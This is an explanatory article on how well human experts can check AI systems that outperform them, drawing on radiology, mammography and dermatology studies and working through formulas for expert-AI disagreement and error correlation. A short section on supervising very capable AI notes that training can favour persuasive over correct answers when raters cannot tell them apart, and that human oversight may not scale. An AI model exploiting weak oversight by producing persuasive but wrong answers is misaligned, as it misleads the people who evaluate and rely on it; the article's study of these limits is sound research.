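# Human expertise as a check on AI that outperforms experts

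## How experts catch AI errors, and when AI has passed the experts

In expert checking of AI, a trained specialist reviews an AI system's answer before anyone acts on it. Radiologists do this with scans and programmers with code. The practice depends on the specialist knowing enough to notice when the system is wrong, which was in doubt well before modern AI. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) traces the difficulty to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl drew attention to how often simple statistical formulas predict better than experts do. This raises the question of how useful a check is once the system is right more often than the specialist.

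In a typical case, software for finding bleeding inside the skull highlighted a bright patch deep in the right side of the brain on a head scan from the emergency department of Geneva University Hospitals. The patch was calcium, not blood, and there was another on the left. A radiologist who knows that calcium often collects in this region on both sides has a reason to dismiss the alarm. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) reports 101 false alarms in 2,153 scans, ten of them caused by calcium.

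The doctors in Geneva worked without seeing the software's output, so the study measured accuracy, not skill at checking. Radiology residents, who are doctors still in specialist training, found 96.4% of the bleeds and the software found 84%. The correct answers came from the senior radiologist's final report, which started from the resident's own draft, so the residents' score is probably a little too high. The software still flagged 6 of the 12 bleeds that the residents missed, which shows that a weaker reader can catch a stronger one's errors. Human experts can likewise catch errors made by software that outperforms them.

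### Two ways to check an answer

A specialist can work out an answer independently and compare it with the system's. A mismatch shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one, so the specialist's response depends on whose judgement they rate higher. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who see a similar tool's markings while they read scans. About half (50.8%) said they trust the software when it agrees with their own reading, and 3.1% said they trust it when it conflicts with their first impression. Fewer than one in five found its false alarms infrequent enough to be acceptable, so their reluctance to trust it over their own reading may be sensible. With a tool that was right more often than they were, the same reluctance would lose most of the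 benefit.

Agreement between experts can also mislead, because both can make the same mistake. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, both radiologists missed eight bleeds among 3,902 examinations. These bleeds were found only because at least one algorithm had flagged them.

The other way to check is to inspect the system's reasons or evidence for a flaw. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of software that diagnoses lung cancer from a CT scan and highlights an artifact outside the lung as its evidence. A radiologist can see that this evidence is bad without knowing whether the patient has cancer. This makes inspection attractive when the system is better at the task than the checker, but Fok and Weld doubt that it often works. Wrong answers frequently come with credible reasons, and right answers sometimes come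 with bad ones. A checker who spots a flaw in the reasons for a right answer either rejects that answer or has to solve the problem from scratch.

Fok and Weld tabulated 29 tasks from earlier experiments on AI explanations. In five of them, the person and the AI together clearly beat either one alone, and in all five the explanation let the person confirm the answer, for example by tracing a highlighted path through a maze. Fok and Weld sorted the explanations into checkable and uncheckable after the results were out, so the pattern only suggests that checkable explanations help.

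Inspection also takes knowledge, since somebody has to know where the lung ends, but the amount needed varies a great deal. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, distinguishes bounded checks, which an easy test can settle, from unbounded checks, which require a highly competent checker.

### Accepting more advice is not the same as judging it better

After checking an AI's answer, specialists either accept it or override it by replacing it with a different answer. Appropriate reliance means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, connect it to discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Discrimination is different from a general tendency to trust or distrust. Automation bias is a tendency to trust automated advice and follow it despite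 evidence against it.

Complementarity means that a human and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing requests for judgment against defendants who had not responded generally did better with an AI assistant than they or the assistant did alone, and they caught most of its mistakes. But *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which the combination did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

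It is tempting to judge human checkers by how often the team ends up right. That number mixes two things. Suppose the AI is right in a share *c* of cases, the person accepts correct advice at rate *a*, and the person overrides wrong advice at rate *r*. On a yes-or-no question,

team accuracy = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *r*.

The total can rise because *a* goes up while *r* goes down. This appears to have happened in an experiment by Mishra and colleagues. They asked 240 people who had some experience of used cars, but were not professional dealers, to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. An AI gave them advice, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right exactly 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another group also saw what it had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications separately, with an explanation for each verdict.

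| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Team accuracy | 61.8% | 66.9% |

Team accuracy rose by five points, but acceptance rose almost as much for wrong advice (8.4 points) as for correct advice (9.6 points), so the second group was more compliant and hardly better at telling the two apart. A participant who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%, more than either group. Successful overrides fell across the experiment's four groups, but the fall was small enough to be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that the richer display did not help people tell correct advice from wrong than that it made them worse at it.

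This problem grows as the AI improves, because a person then gains more team accuracy by ceasing to check its advice. Under the same formula, if a person becomes one point more likely to accept any advice, good or bad, team accuracy changes by 2*c* − 1 points. That is half a point when the AI is right 75% of the time and nine tenths of a point when it is right 95% of the time.

Researchers therefore measure acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does so only for cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, because nothing can be learned from people accepting advice they already agreed with. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little and the loss from accepting its advice in the wrong cases. The method found a large loss of the second kind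 even in an earlier experiment where people and AI together had done better than either alone. Most of this research, however, concerns novices, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

The definition of appropriate reliance is also disputed. Fok and Weld object that nobody can grade reliance as appropriate until the outcome is known, and they would rather grade the strategy than the result. If a person is right 60% of the time and a system 99.999% of the time, an unsure person does well to accept the system's answer, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

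### How an expert could become a relative novice

An expert's knowledge edge is what the expert knows about a case that the AI's answer does not already reflect and that lets the expert see an error. In the Geneva scan, it was the fact about calcium. An expert can have an edge without being more accurate overall. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) formalizes this. An algorithm is given some data, X, while the expert has X and additional information, U, such as how the patient looks in person. Even if the algorithm uses X well enough to be more accurate than the expert, U may still contain information the algorithm lacks.

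The worry about AI that outperforms experts can be set out in steps.

1. **Experts catch AI errors through a knowledge edge.** Part of this is logic, because nobody can reliably pick out wrong answers without some information that separates them from right ones. That the information comes from expertise, and not from some glitch that anyone could see, needs evidence.
2. **A more accurate system leaves less of that edge.** This needs evidence. Arithmetic guarantees only that fewer errors remain: a system that is right in 99% of cases leaves at most one case in a hundred to correct. It does not settle what share of the remaining errors an expert can see. An upgrade might remove the mistakes that experts found easy to spot, or the ones they could not see either.
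3. **The expert then depends on cues a novice would use**, such as how fluent the answer is or how good the system's record has been. It is a matter of logic that a person with no relevant knowledge of the case has only general cues left. Whether experts in that position turn to such cues, or simply stick to their own answer, is a matter of evidence.

If all of this holds, the specialist has become a relative novice, someone who is trained but less accurate than the system under review, and who therefore compares to it roughly as a novice does to an expert. The second step is the weak point, because a specialist who is less accurate than the system may still have something to add.

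There is already some evidence on the third step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gathers studies in which people took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. It also describes experienced developers who assumed that an AI agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. *Ascertaining Learning* cites research in which undergraduates sometimes judged proofs by their format and symbols instead of their logic. The developers are the more interesting case because they had real expertise. But they took these shortcuts for efficiency, so it is unclear whether they could have found the errors by looking harder.

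### Better on average, worse on some cases

AI has passed skilled people in several fields. In medicine, Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The tests used simulations rather than real consultations, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). In mathematics, The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about distances between points. AI's lead is smaller in forecasting. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*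 (2026), but Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots.

In other tasks, experts still outperform AI. In *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues (2026) compared how well two radiologists and two commercial systems found lung nodules on routine chest scans. The radiologists found 90.4% and 94.3% of the nodules, while the systems found 89.2% and 80.2%. The systems also raised more false alarms, some at places where a blood vessel forks. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, found that results varied by task and that the evidence was often weak.

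All of these are averages, which can hide differences in individual cases. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 454 women who developed a second cancer in the opposite breast. AI found 59.7% of the cancers on mammograms and radiologists found 53.5%. These figures don't account for false alarms. The AI caught 66 cancers that the radiologists missed, but it missed 38 that they caught. Those 38 cases help someone checking the AI only if there is a way to identify them beforehand.

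Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, worked out a way to look for such cases. They search for a group that a whole family of algorithms cannot tell apart. Formally, a group *S* qualifies if, for every algorithm *f* in the family,

|Cov(*f*(X), Y | X ∈ *S*)| ≤ α,

where Y is the true outcome and α is a small number. Within the group, in other words, the algorithms' predictions hardly move with the truth. If an expert's judgements do move with it, the expert has information that no algorithm in the family has captured.

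Alur and colleagues tried this on 500 chest X-rays, with eight algorithms and three radiologists looking for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But on the 148 X-rays (29.6%) that all eight algorithms called positive, the radiologists beat every algorithm on the correlation measure used in the study. They correctly cleared between 19.0% and 47.6% of the patients in this group who did not have the condition.

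That result is easy to overstate, because the radiologists also missed between 6.6% and 27.4% of the real collapses in the group. The published rates imply that 106 patients had the condition and 42 did not, so calling everybody positive would be right 106 times. The radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times. They had an advantage in knowledge, but letting them overrule the algorithms on these patients would have added almost nothing to plain accuracy. The gain would have to come from combining the two judgements, or from a setting where a false alarm is worse than a miss. The answer key was also a majority vote of five other radiologists, so the test partly measured agreement with colleagues.

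Specialists can sometimes see an AI's weak spots directly. Of the two systems that Watanabe and colleagues tested, one did worse on nodules near the centre of the lung, and the other on large masses and on patients with ten or more nodules. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, report that leading AI models stop reading an image at the first finding and follow a misleading patient history over correct imaging. Their 32 cases were deliberately difficult, so the study identifies kinds of error but doesn't show how common they are. One of the three researchers also works for a company that invites AI laboratories to test models on the unreleased cases. Often nobody has reported where the weak spots are. When an OpenAI model outperformed emergency doctors in a study in *Science*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out, in Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency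 triage diagnosis trial*, that there was no information on which patients it was worse at diagnosing.

### Supervising very capable AI

AI developers face the same problem, because they train and evaluate their systems partly by having people rate answers, write grading criteria and decide what counts as success. If those people cannot tell a correct answer from a persuasive one, training will favour persuasive answers and evaluation will miss the difference. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people can amplify oversight, but nobody has shown that it scales indefinitely. AI also passes human ability unevenly, so a grader may be an expert on one answer and a relative novice on the next, with nothing to signal the change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI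 Research* (2026) warns that the volume of AI output may overwhelm reviewers long before its content is beyond expert understanding. Experts would then have the knowledge to check the output but not the time, and giving them less to review would help more than giving them better tools for judging what they cannot follow.

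## How likely an expert is to be right when the two disagree

When an expert and an AI disagree on a question with only two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the expert depends on how often each is right in general.

Let *h* be the share of cases the expert gets right and, from here on, let *a* be the share the AI gets right. Suppose that their errors are independent, so the expert is no more likely to be wrong on a case because the AI is wrong on it. The expert is then right and the AI wrong in a share *h*(1 − *a*) of all cases, and the AI is right and the expert wrong in a share *a*(1 − *h*). Together these are all the disagreements, so

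P(expert right, given disagreement) = *h*(1 − *a*) / [*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)].

For an expert who is right 85% of the time, the formula gives these results:

| AI accuracy | Expert right, AI wrong | Expert wrong, AI right | Chance the expert is right in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 21.25% | 11.25% | 65% |
| 85% | 12.75% | 12.75% | 50% |
| 95% | 4.25% | 14.25% | 23% |
| 99% | 0.85% | 14.85% | 5% |

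The expert is equally skilled in every row. The weakest AI is wrong in about two out of three disagreements, but the expert is wrong in about 19 out of 20 disagreements with the strongest AI.

The formula fits the results of at least one real study well. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalyses seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In one of them, radiologists reading knee MRI scans were right 76% of the time before seeing the AI's answer, and a simulated AI was right 80% of the time. For those accuracies, the formula predicts that the radiologists will be right in 44% of disagreements. They were right in 223 of 507 (44%).

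### What overriding the AI can gain and lose

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) calculates the most that anyone could gain by choosing between a human's answer and an AI's. The correction opportunity is the share of cases in which only the human is right, and the override risk is the share in which only the AI is right. An ideal selector would pick the right answer whenever either party has it. Its accuracy would exceed the AI's by the correction opportunity and the human's by the override risk, so its gain over the better of the two would be the smaller of these quantities.

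When the AI is more accurate than the expert, the correction opportunity is the smaller quantity. It consists only of AI errors, so it cannot exceed 1 − *a*. An ideal selector using the expert in the table would raise the accuracy of an AI that is right 95% of the time by 4.25 percentage points, to 99.25%. It would add only 0.85 points if the AI were right 99% of the time.

The override risk minus the correction opportunity always equals *a* − *h*, because the cases that both get right add equally to both accuracies. In the 95% row, 14.25 − 4.25 is 10 points, the same as 95 − 85. This holds whether or not the errors are independent, so an expert who is less accurate than the AI is wrong in most of their disagreements, however different their knowledge is. Even if the expert in this row caught every one of the AI's errors, they would be right in the 5% of cases where the AI is wrong, but wrong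 in another 15% where the AI is right. They would therefore be right in only a quarter of the disagreements, slightly more than the 23% for independent errors.

An expert can therefore improve on a better AI only by choosing which disagreements to act on. Campagner and colleagues prove that if the final answer differs from the AI's only where the human disagreed with it, a team whose AI is more accurate than its human beats that AI exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. The knee radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of the 507 disagreements and were right in 202 of those (46%). Their final accuracy was 77%, below the AI's 80%. The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in four of the seven studies, and in all four it was also more accurate than their final decisions.

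### When both make the same mistakes

Independent errors are a generous assumption. A blurred scan is hard for everyone, and an expert and an AI often work from the same evidence. Error correlation measures how far their mistakes fall on the same cases. It is zero when the errors are independent and positive when they coincide more often than chance would produce. If the correlation is ρ, then

P(both wrong) = (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*) + ρ√[*h*(1 − *h*)*a*(1 − *a*)].

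Each additional case that both get wrong reduces the correction opportunity (cases only the expert gets right) and the override risk (cases only the AI gets right) by the same amount. If the expert is right 85% of the time and the AI 95%, a correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises the share of cases both get wrong to 3.1%, from 0.75% with independent errors. The correction opportunity falls from 4.25% to 1.9%, and the override risk falls from 14.25% to 11.9%. Because the correction opportunity was smaller to begin with, it shrinks by a larger proportion, and the expert's chance of being right in a disagreement drops from 23% to about 14%.

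For two parties this unequal, the correlation between their errors cannot exceed about 0.55. At that point the expert makes every error the AI makes, and so is never right where the AI is wrong, despite still being right 85% of the time overall.

The correlation between human and AI errors may be higher than 0.3. The counts for the knee study imply only about 0.04, but that AI was simulated, which may be why its errors overlapped so little with the radiologists'. Another study in the same collection used a real AI tool, with 21 endoscopists diagnosing growths in the bowel from video clips. The endoscopist and the AI were both wrong in 1,371 of 10,580 readings, about twice the 663 expected if their errors were independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.36. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between AI models and groups of three people recruited online, who judged such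 things as whether an AI's planned action was unsafe. The correlation between two AI models was higher, at 0.60, so even a person with no special training may be a more useful check on a model than another model is.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes how overlap can do further damage when people count the same evidence twice. For example, a doctor who has already taken a test result into account may treat an AI's matching diagnosis as fresh evidence, even though the AI used the same result. In the paper's mathematical model, people who make this mistake can make worse decisions with a weak AI than with none. As the AI improves, it eventually does better alone than with such a person, unless people also get better at using it.

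In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) derive a limit on how correlated the errors of a person and an AI can be. Above that limit, no rule for combining their answers and stated confidence can beat the better of the two, because most of the remaining disagreements are cases where both are close to guessing. In 4,000 pairings of a person with an AI model on an image-labelling task, pairs below the limit gained an average of 4.2 percentage points over the better partner, while pairs above it gained 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The results do not cover discussions in which the two reach an answer that neither had at the start.

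The paper's closed formula for the threshold does not settle the case of a much better AI because, according to a footnote in the paper, it is an approximation for partners of similar accuracy who do little better than chance. It gives a sensible threshold of about 0.5 for two partners who are each right about half the time. For an expert who is right 85% of the time and an AI that is right 95% of the time, it gives 4.7, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. Outside the formula's range, the threshold also depends on how well each party's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

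An older experiment supports the same conclusion without relying on that formula. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had people and image-recognition programs label distorted photographs. A person paired with a program beat both a pair of people and a pair of programs only when the person and the program were fairly close in accuracy. Their model predicts that the gap in accuracy could be larger if the person's and the program's judgements were less correlated, but that it would still have a limit if they were completely uncorrelated.

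### Disagreement as a verdict and as an alarm

When an expert disagrees with an AI, replacing the AI's answer with the expert's own has very different results from looking for more evidence before anyone decides.

If an expert is right in 85% of cases and an AI in 95%, and their errors are independent, then over 1,000 cases the AI makes 50 errors and the two disagree 185 times. The expert is right in about 42 of those disagreements. Always using the expert's answer would correct those 42 errors but introduce about 142 new ones, for a total of 150, the same number the expert would make alone.

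Suppose the 185 cases go to a further test instead, such as another kind of scan. A perfect test would leave seven or eight errors overall. An imperfect test would still improve on the AI if it were right in more than 77% of these cases, which is the AI's own accuracy on them. These cases may also be harder than usual, so the test's general accuracy could be a poor guide to how well it would do on them.

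Correlated errors also make disagreement a weaker warning that the AI is wrong. At a correlation of 0.3, the expert and the AI disagree in about 138 cases, which include only about 19 of the AI's 50 errors. In the other 31 cases, the expert makes the same mistake, so no disagreement prompts a second look. Agreement also becomes less reassuring, because the shared answer is wrong 3.6% of the time when they agree, compared with 0.9% when errors are independent.

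In breast screening, disagreement between readers already leads to further review. In a German programme covering 15,356 women, two radiologists and an AI system each read every mammogram separately. If any of the three found it suspicious, a group of specialists discussed it and decided whether to call the woman back for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI's flags sent 861 additional cases to discussion. These led to 149 more recalls, which found 10 cancers in addition to the 105 that the radiologists had flagged. The AI missed 13 of the 115. When a woman had a biopsy, the result showed whether she had cancer, so nobody had to decide which reader was better. But the study counted a woman as healthy if the group chose not to recall her, so it could not show whether the group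 had wrongly dismissed some of the AI's flags.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) had more than three years of follow-up, so it could check whether the specialists or the AI had been right. It used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two British centres and replaced the second human reader with an AI. Pairs of specialists then arbitrated. At one centre they did so only when the first reader and the AI disagreed, and at the other whenever either flagged the woman for recall. Arbitration raised the share of healthy women who were correctly not recalled from 88.2% to 96.8%. But the specialists also overruled the AI on 93 women it had flagged who had cancer or developed it during follow-up. In 80 of them, the cancer was found only later, between screening rounds or at the next one.

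The arbitrators had some reason to doubt the AI. Of the 84 women in this group whose cancer had a recorded location, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36. Still, arbitration mostly adds another opinion from someone with similar training, who is likely to make the same mistakes as the first reader, while a biopsy provides new information.

Alarms also take up specialists' time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) estimates that using AI as the second reader would increase arbitration readings by 60.3%. Total reading time would still fall by 32.1%, because the AI would take over nearly half of the first-round readings.

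### When a less accurate expert should still override

The figure of 23% is an average over all disagreements, and experts are surer of some cases than of others. Suppose the expert is calibrated, so that 99% of the answers they give with 99% confidence are right. Say they are 99% sure in half of the 1,000 cases and 71% sure in the other half, which averages to 85%, while the AI is right 95% of the time in both halves. If the expert overrides the AI only when 99% sure, they override it about 30 times and are right in about 25 of those cases, which raises accuracy from 95% to 97%. If they overrode it in every disagreement, accuracy would fall to 85%.

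A calibrated expert should therefore override the AI when their confidence in their answer is higher than the AI's reliability on cases of that kind. As the subtraction used earlier shows, the expert is right in most of the disagreements within any group of cases exactly when they are more accurate than the AI in that group.

The expert may not know how reliable the AI is in that group, and the AI may be even more accurate than the expert on cases the expert finds obvious. Suppose the expert is 99% sure in 500 cases and wrong in five of them, so their confidence is perfectly calibrated. The AI is right in those five cases and wrong in two others, which makes it right 99.6% of the time. The expert and the AI then disagree in seven cases, and the expert is right in two of them.

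*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a limit on any fixed rule that turns two calibrated confidence levels, the expert's and the AI's, into a yes-or-no decision. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, it will do worse than the less accurate of the two in some situation. The exception is that a calibrated expert who is completely sure can safely override the AI. The theorem limits what a rule can guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often sensible rules fail in practice. It does suggest that people need records of how the expert and the AI performed on the same past cases. A system needs the same records to decide which cases to pass to a human.

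With such records, less accurate experts can still help. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, asked neuroscientists and three language models to distinguish real summaries of experiments from versions with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists. A statistical rule combined their answers, weighting each by past performance and stated confidence. Adding a human improved every team of one or more models. When the rule ignored confidence, adding a human no longer reliably helped. The models were versions of Llama 2, which is now several generations old. The researchers avoided stronger models because humans might have nothing to add to a vastly superior partner.

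An AI's confidence can help an expert judge how reliable it is on the case at hand. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025), people can sometimes make better decisions with a less accurate AI than with a more accurate one, if the less accurate AI's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Overall scores are less useful for judging a single case. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out that evidence of a team's success comes from past cases with known answers, and does not show whom to rely on now.

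The override rule also treats all errors as equally bad. If missing a disease does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, investigating the patient is worthwhile whenever the chance of disease is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. So when an expert suspects disease and the AI does not, a 23% chance that the expert is right is enough to justify investigating. When the AI suspects disease and the expert does not, the expert should be more than 91% sure that the patient is healthy before dismissing the warning.

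But the expert's chance of being right can depend heavily on whether the expert or the AI is the one who suspects disease. Suppose that one patient in 100 has the disease, that the expert and the AI are each as accurate on sick patients as on healthy ones, and that their errors are independent. An expert who suspects disease when the AI does not is then right only 0.3% of the time, while an expert who judges a patient healthy when the AI warns of disease is right 97% of the time. Averaged over all disagreements, the expert is still right 23% of the time. Even if a missed case is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the expert should defer to the AI in the first case and override it in the second. When both suspect disease, the chance that the patient has it is about 52%, and investigating is clearly worthwhile.

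## What experience protects against when AI advice is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the AI's advice doesn't affect the expert's answer. In practice, experts often see the AI's answer before they decide, and wrong advice can keep them from making a diagnosis they would have reached alone. Several experiments have tested whether experience helps experts resist wrong advice.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 19.8%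 of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%, according to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right, with all three groups scoring about 80%. When the suggestion was wrong, experience gave only partial protection. The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience according to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* (2023), still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. Their accuracy over all 40 test mammograms works out at about 71%, barely above the 70% that the simulated AI would have scored alone. For the inexperienced radiologists, it works out at about 62%.

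These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to read, so the drop could overstate the harm done by the suggestions. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes a comparison with no advice. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, once with an AI's markings and once without. Some markings were false alarms. One, for example, was on a funnel-shaped widening where a small artery leaves a larger one, which is harmless but resembles an aneurysm.

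On the scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers gave an all-clear in 63.3% of readings without the AI and 23.3% with it. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. The least and most experienced readers did equally well on these scans without the AI, but the most experienced kept to their judgement when the AI contradicted it. There were only three readers at each level, so one unusually stubborn or suggestible person could have changed the result considerably.

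An AI can also mislead by failing to mark something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI missed was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. The study was small, had an unusually large share of AI errors, and did not compare levels of experience. But the readers were working professionals, and when an AI marks nothing, readers have no claim to check against what they know.

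### How doctors and lay people use an explanation

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested how AI explanations affect people with different amounts of medical knowledge. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

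With a written explanation, people's accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. With the prediction alone, it rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. Because the AI was right five times out of six, the written explanation still produced the largest overall gain. If people reacted the same way to AIs with other accuracy rates, written explanations would produce better overall results than predictions alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would therefore choose the written explanation, even though it reduced people's accuracy the most when the AI was wrong.

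The explanations of wrong answers mostly described features that were really there. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and the language model's explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and a lay person could confirm it in the photograph. But only someone who knew what benign moles can look like would see why the asymmetry did not prove the mole was melanoma.

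In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin condition in each photograph themselves. Wrong AI predictions barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe), Xu says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's explanation against their training, while a lay person may use the same explanation to form their first opinion.

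The physicians' confidence fits this account. Without AI, it was almost unrelated to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.08), but with written explanations the correlation was 0.49. Accuracy improved by 17.7 points with written explanations and 25.8 with the bare prediction, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The physicians may therefore have used the explanations mainly to decide how sure to be. The experiment recorded their answers and confidence but not their reasoning, so Xu's account of that reasoning remains an interpretation.

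The physicians' resistance is also less impressive because they had few right answers to lose. Working alone, they put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong predictions. If they were as accurate on those cases as on the rest, each had about 0.3 right answers to lose, compared with 1.4 for each lay participant. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would not have lost any accuracy. With the AI's help, the physicians put the right diagnosis first about 33% of the time, although the AI was right in about 79% of cases, so they evidently did not follow much of its correct advice either.

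Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether the AI was right or wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as resistance to the AI growing with clinical experience, which would place students between the public and physicians. But the public did a different and easier task, so only the students and physicians are directly comparable. Participants counted as "deferential" if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, their share was about 7 percentage points higher among the students. The label would also fit someone who ignored the AI and got the hard cases wrong, so it partly measures skill.

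If experts resist errors by comparing the AI's answer with their own, they need to form their own first. When physicians saw the AI's prediction and written explanation before making a diagnosis, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher than when they made a diagnosis first, but their final accuracy was about the same. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in which 70 physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physicians went first, a difference that could be due to chance. It also describes an experiment with heart sounds in which recording a judgement first did not improve overall accuracy. Asking experts to answer first is a sensible precaution, but these studies don't show that it makes them more accurate.

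### Lists, reasoning and bare answers

The way an AI presents its answer can make a large difference even among experienced specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 20 cases to each of 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. One group worked alone. The others saw answers from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers planted no errors, so the wrong answers were the model's own.

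| Format | AI's first answer was right | Radiologists followed it when right | Radiologists followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The figures are ranges because Spitzer and colleagues counted cases with sound and faulty explanations separately. When the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a list followed it at least twice as often as radiologists who saw the other formats. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and so discourages doctors from thinking of anything else. That could explain the errors in the four cases where the right diagnosis was missing from the list, but not in the three where it was listed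 second.

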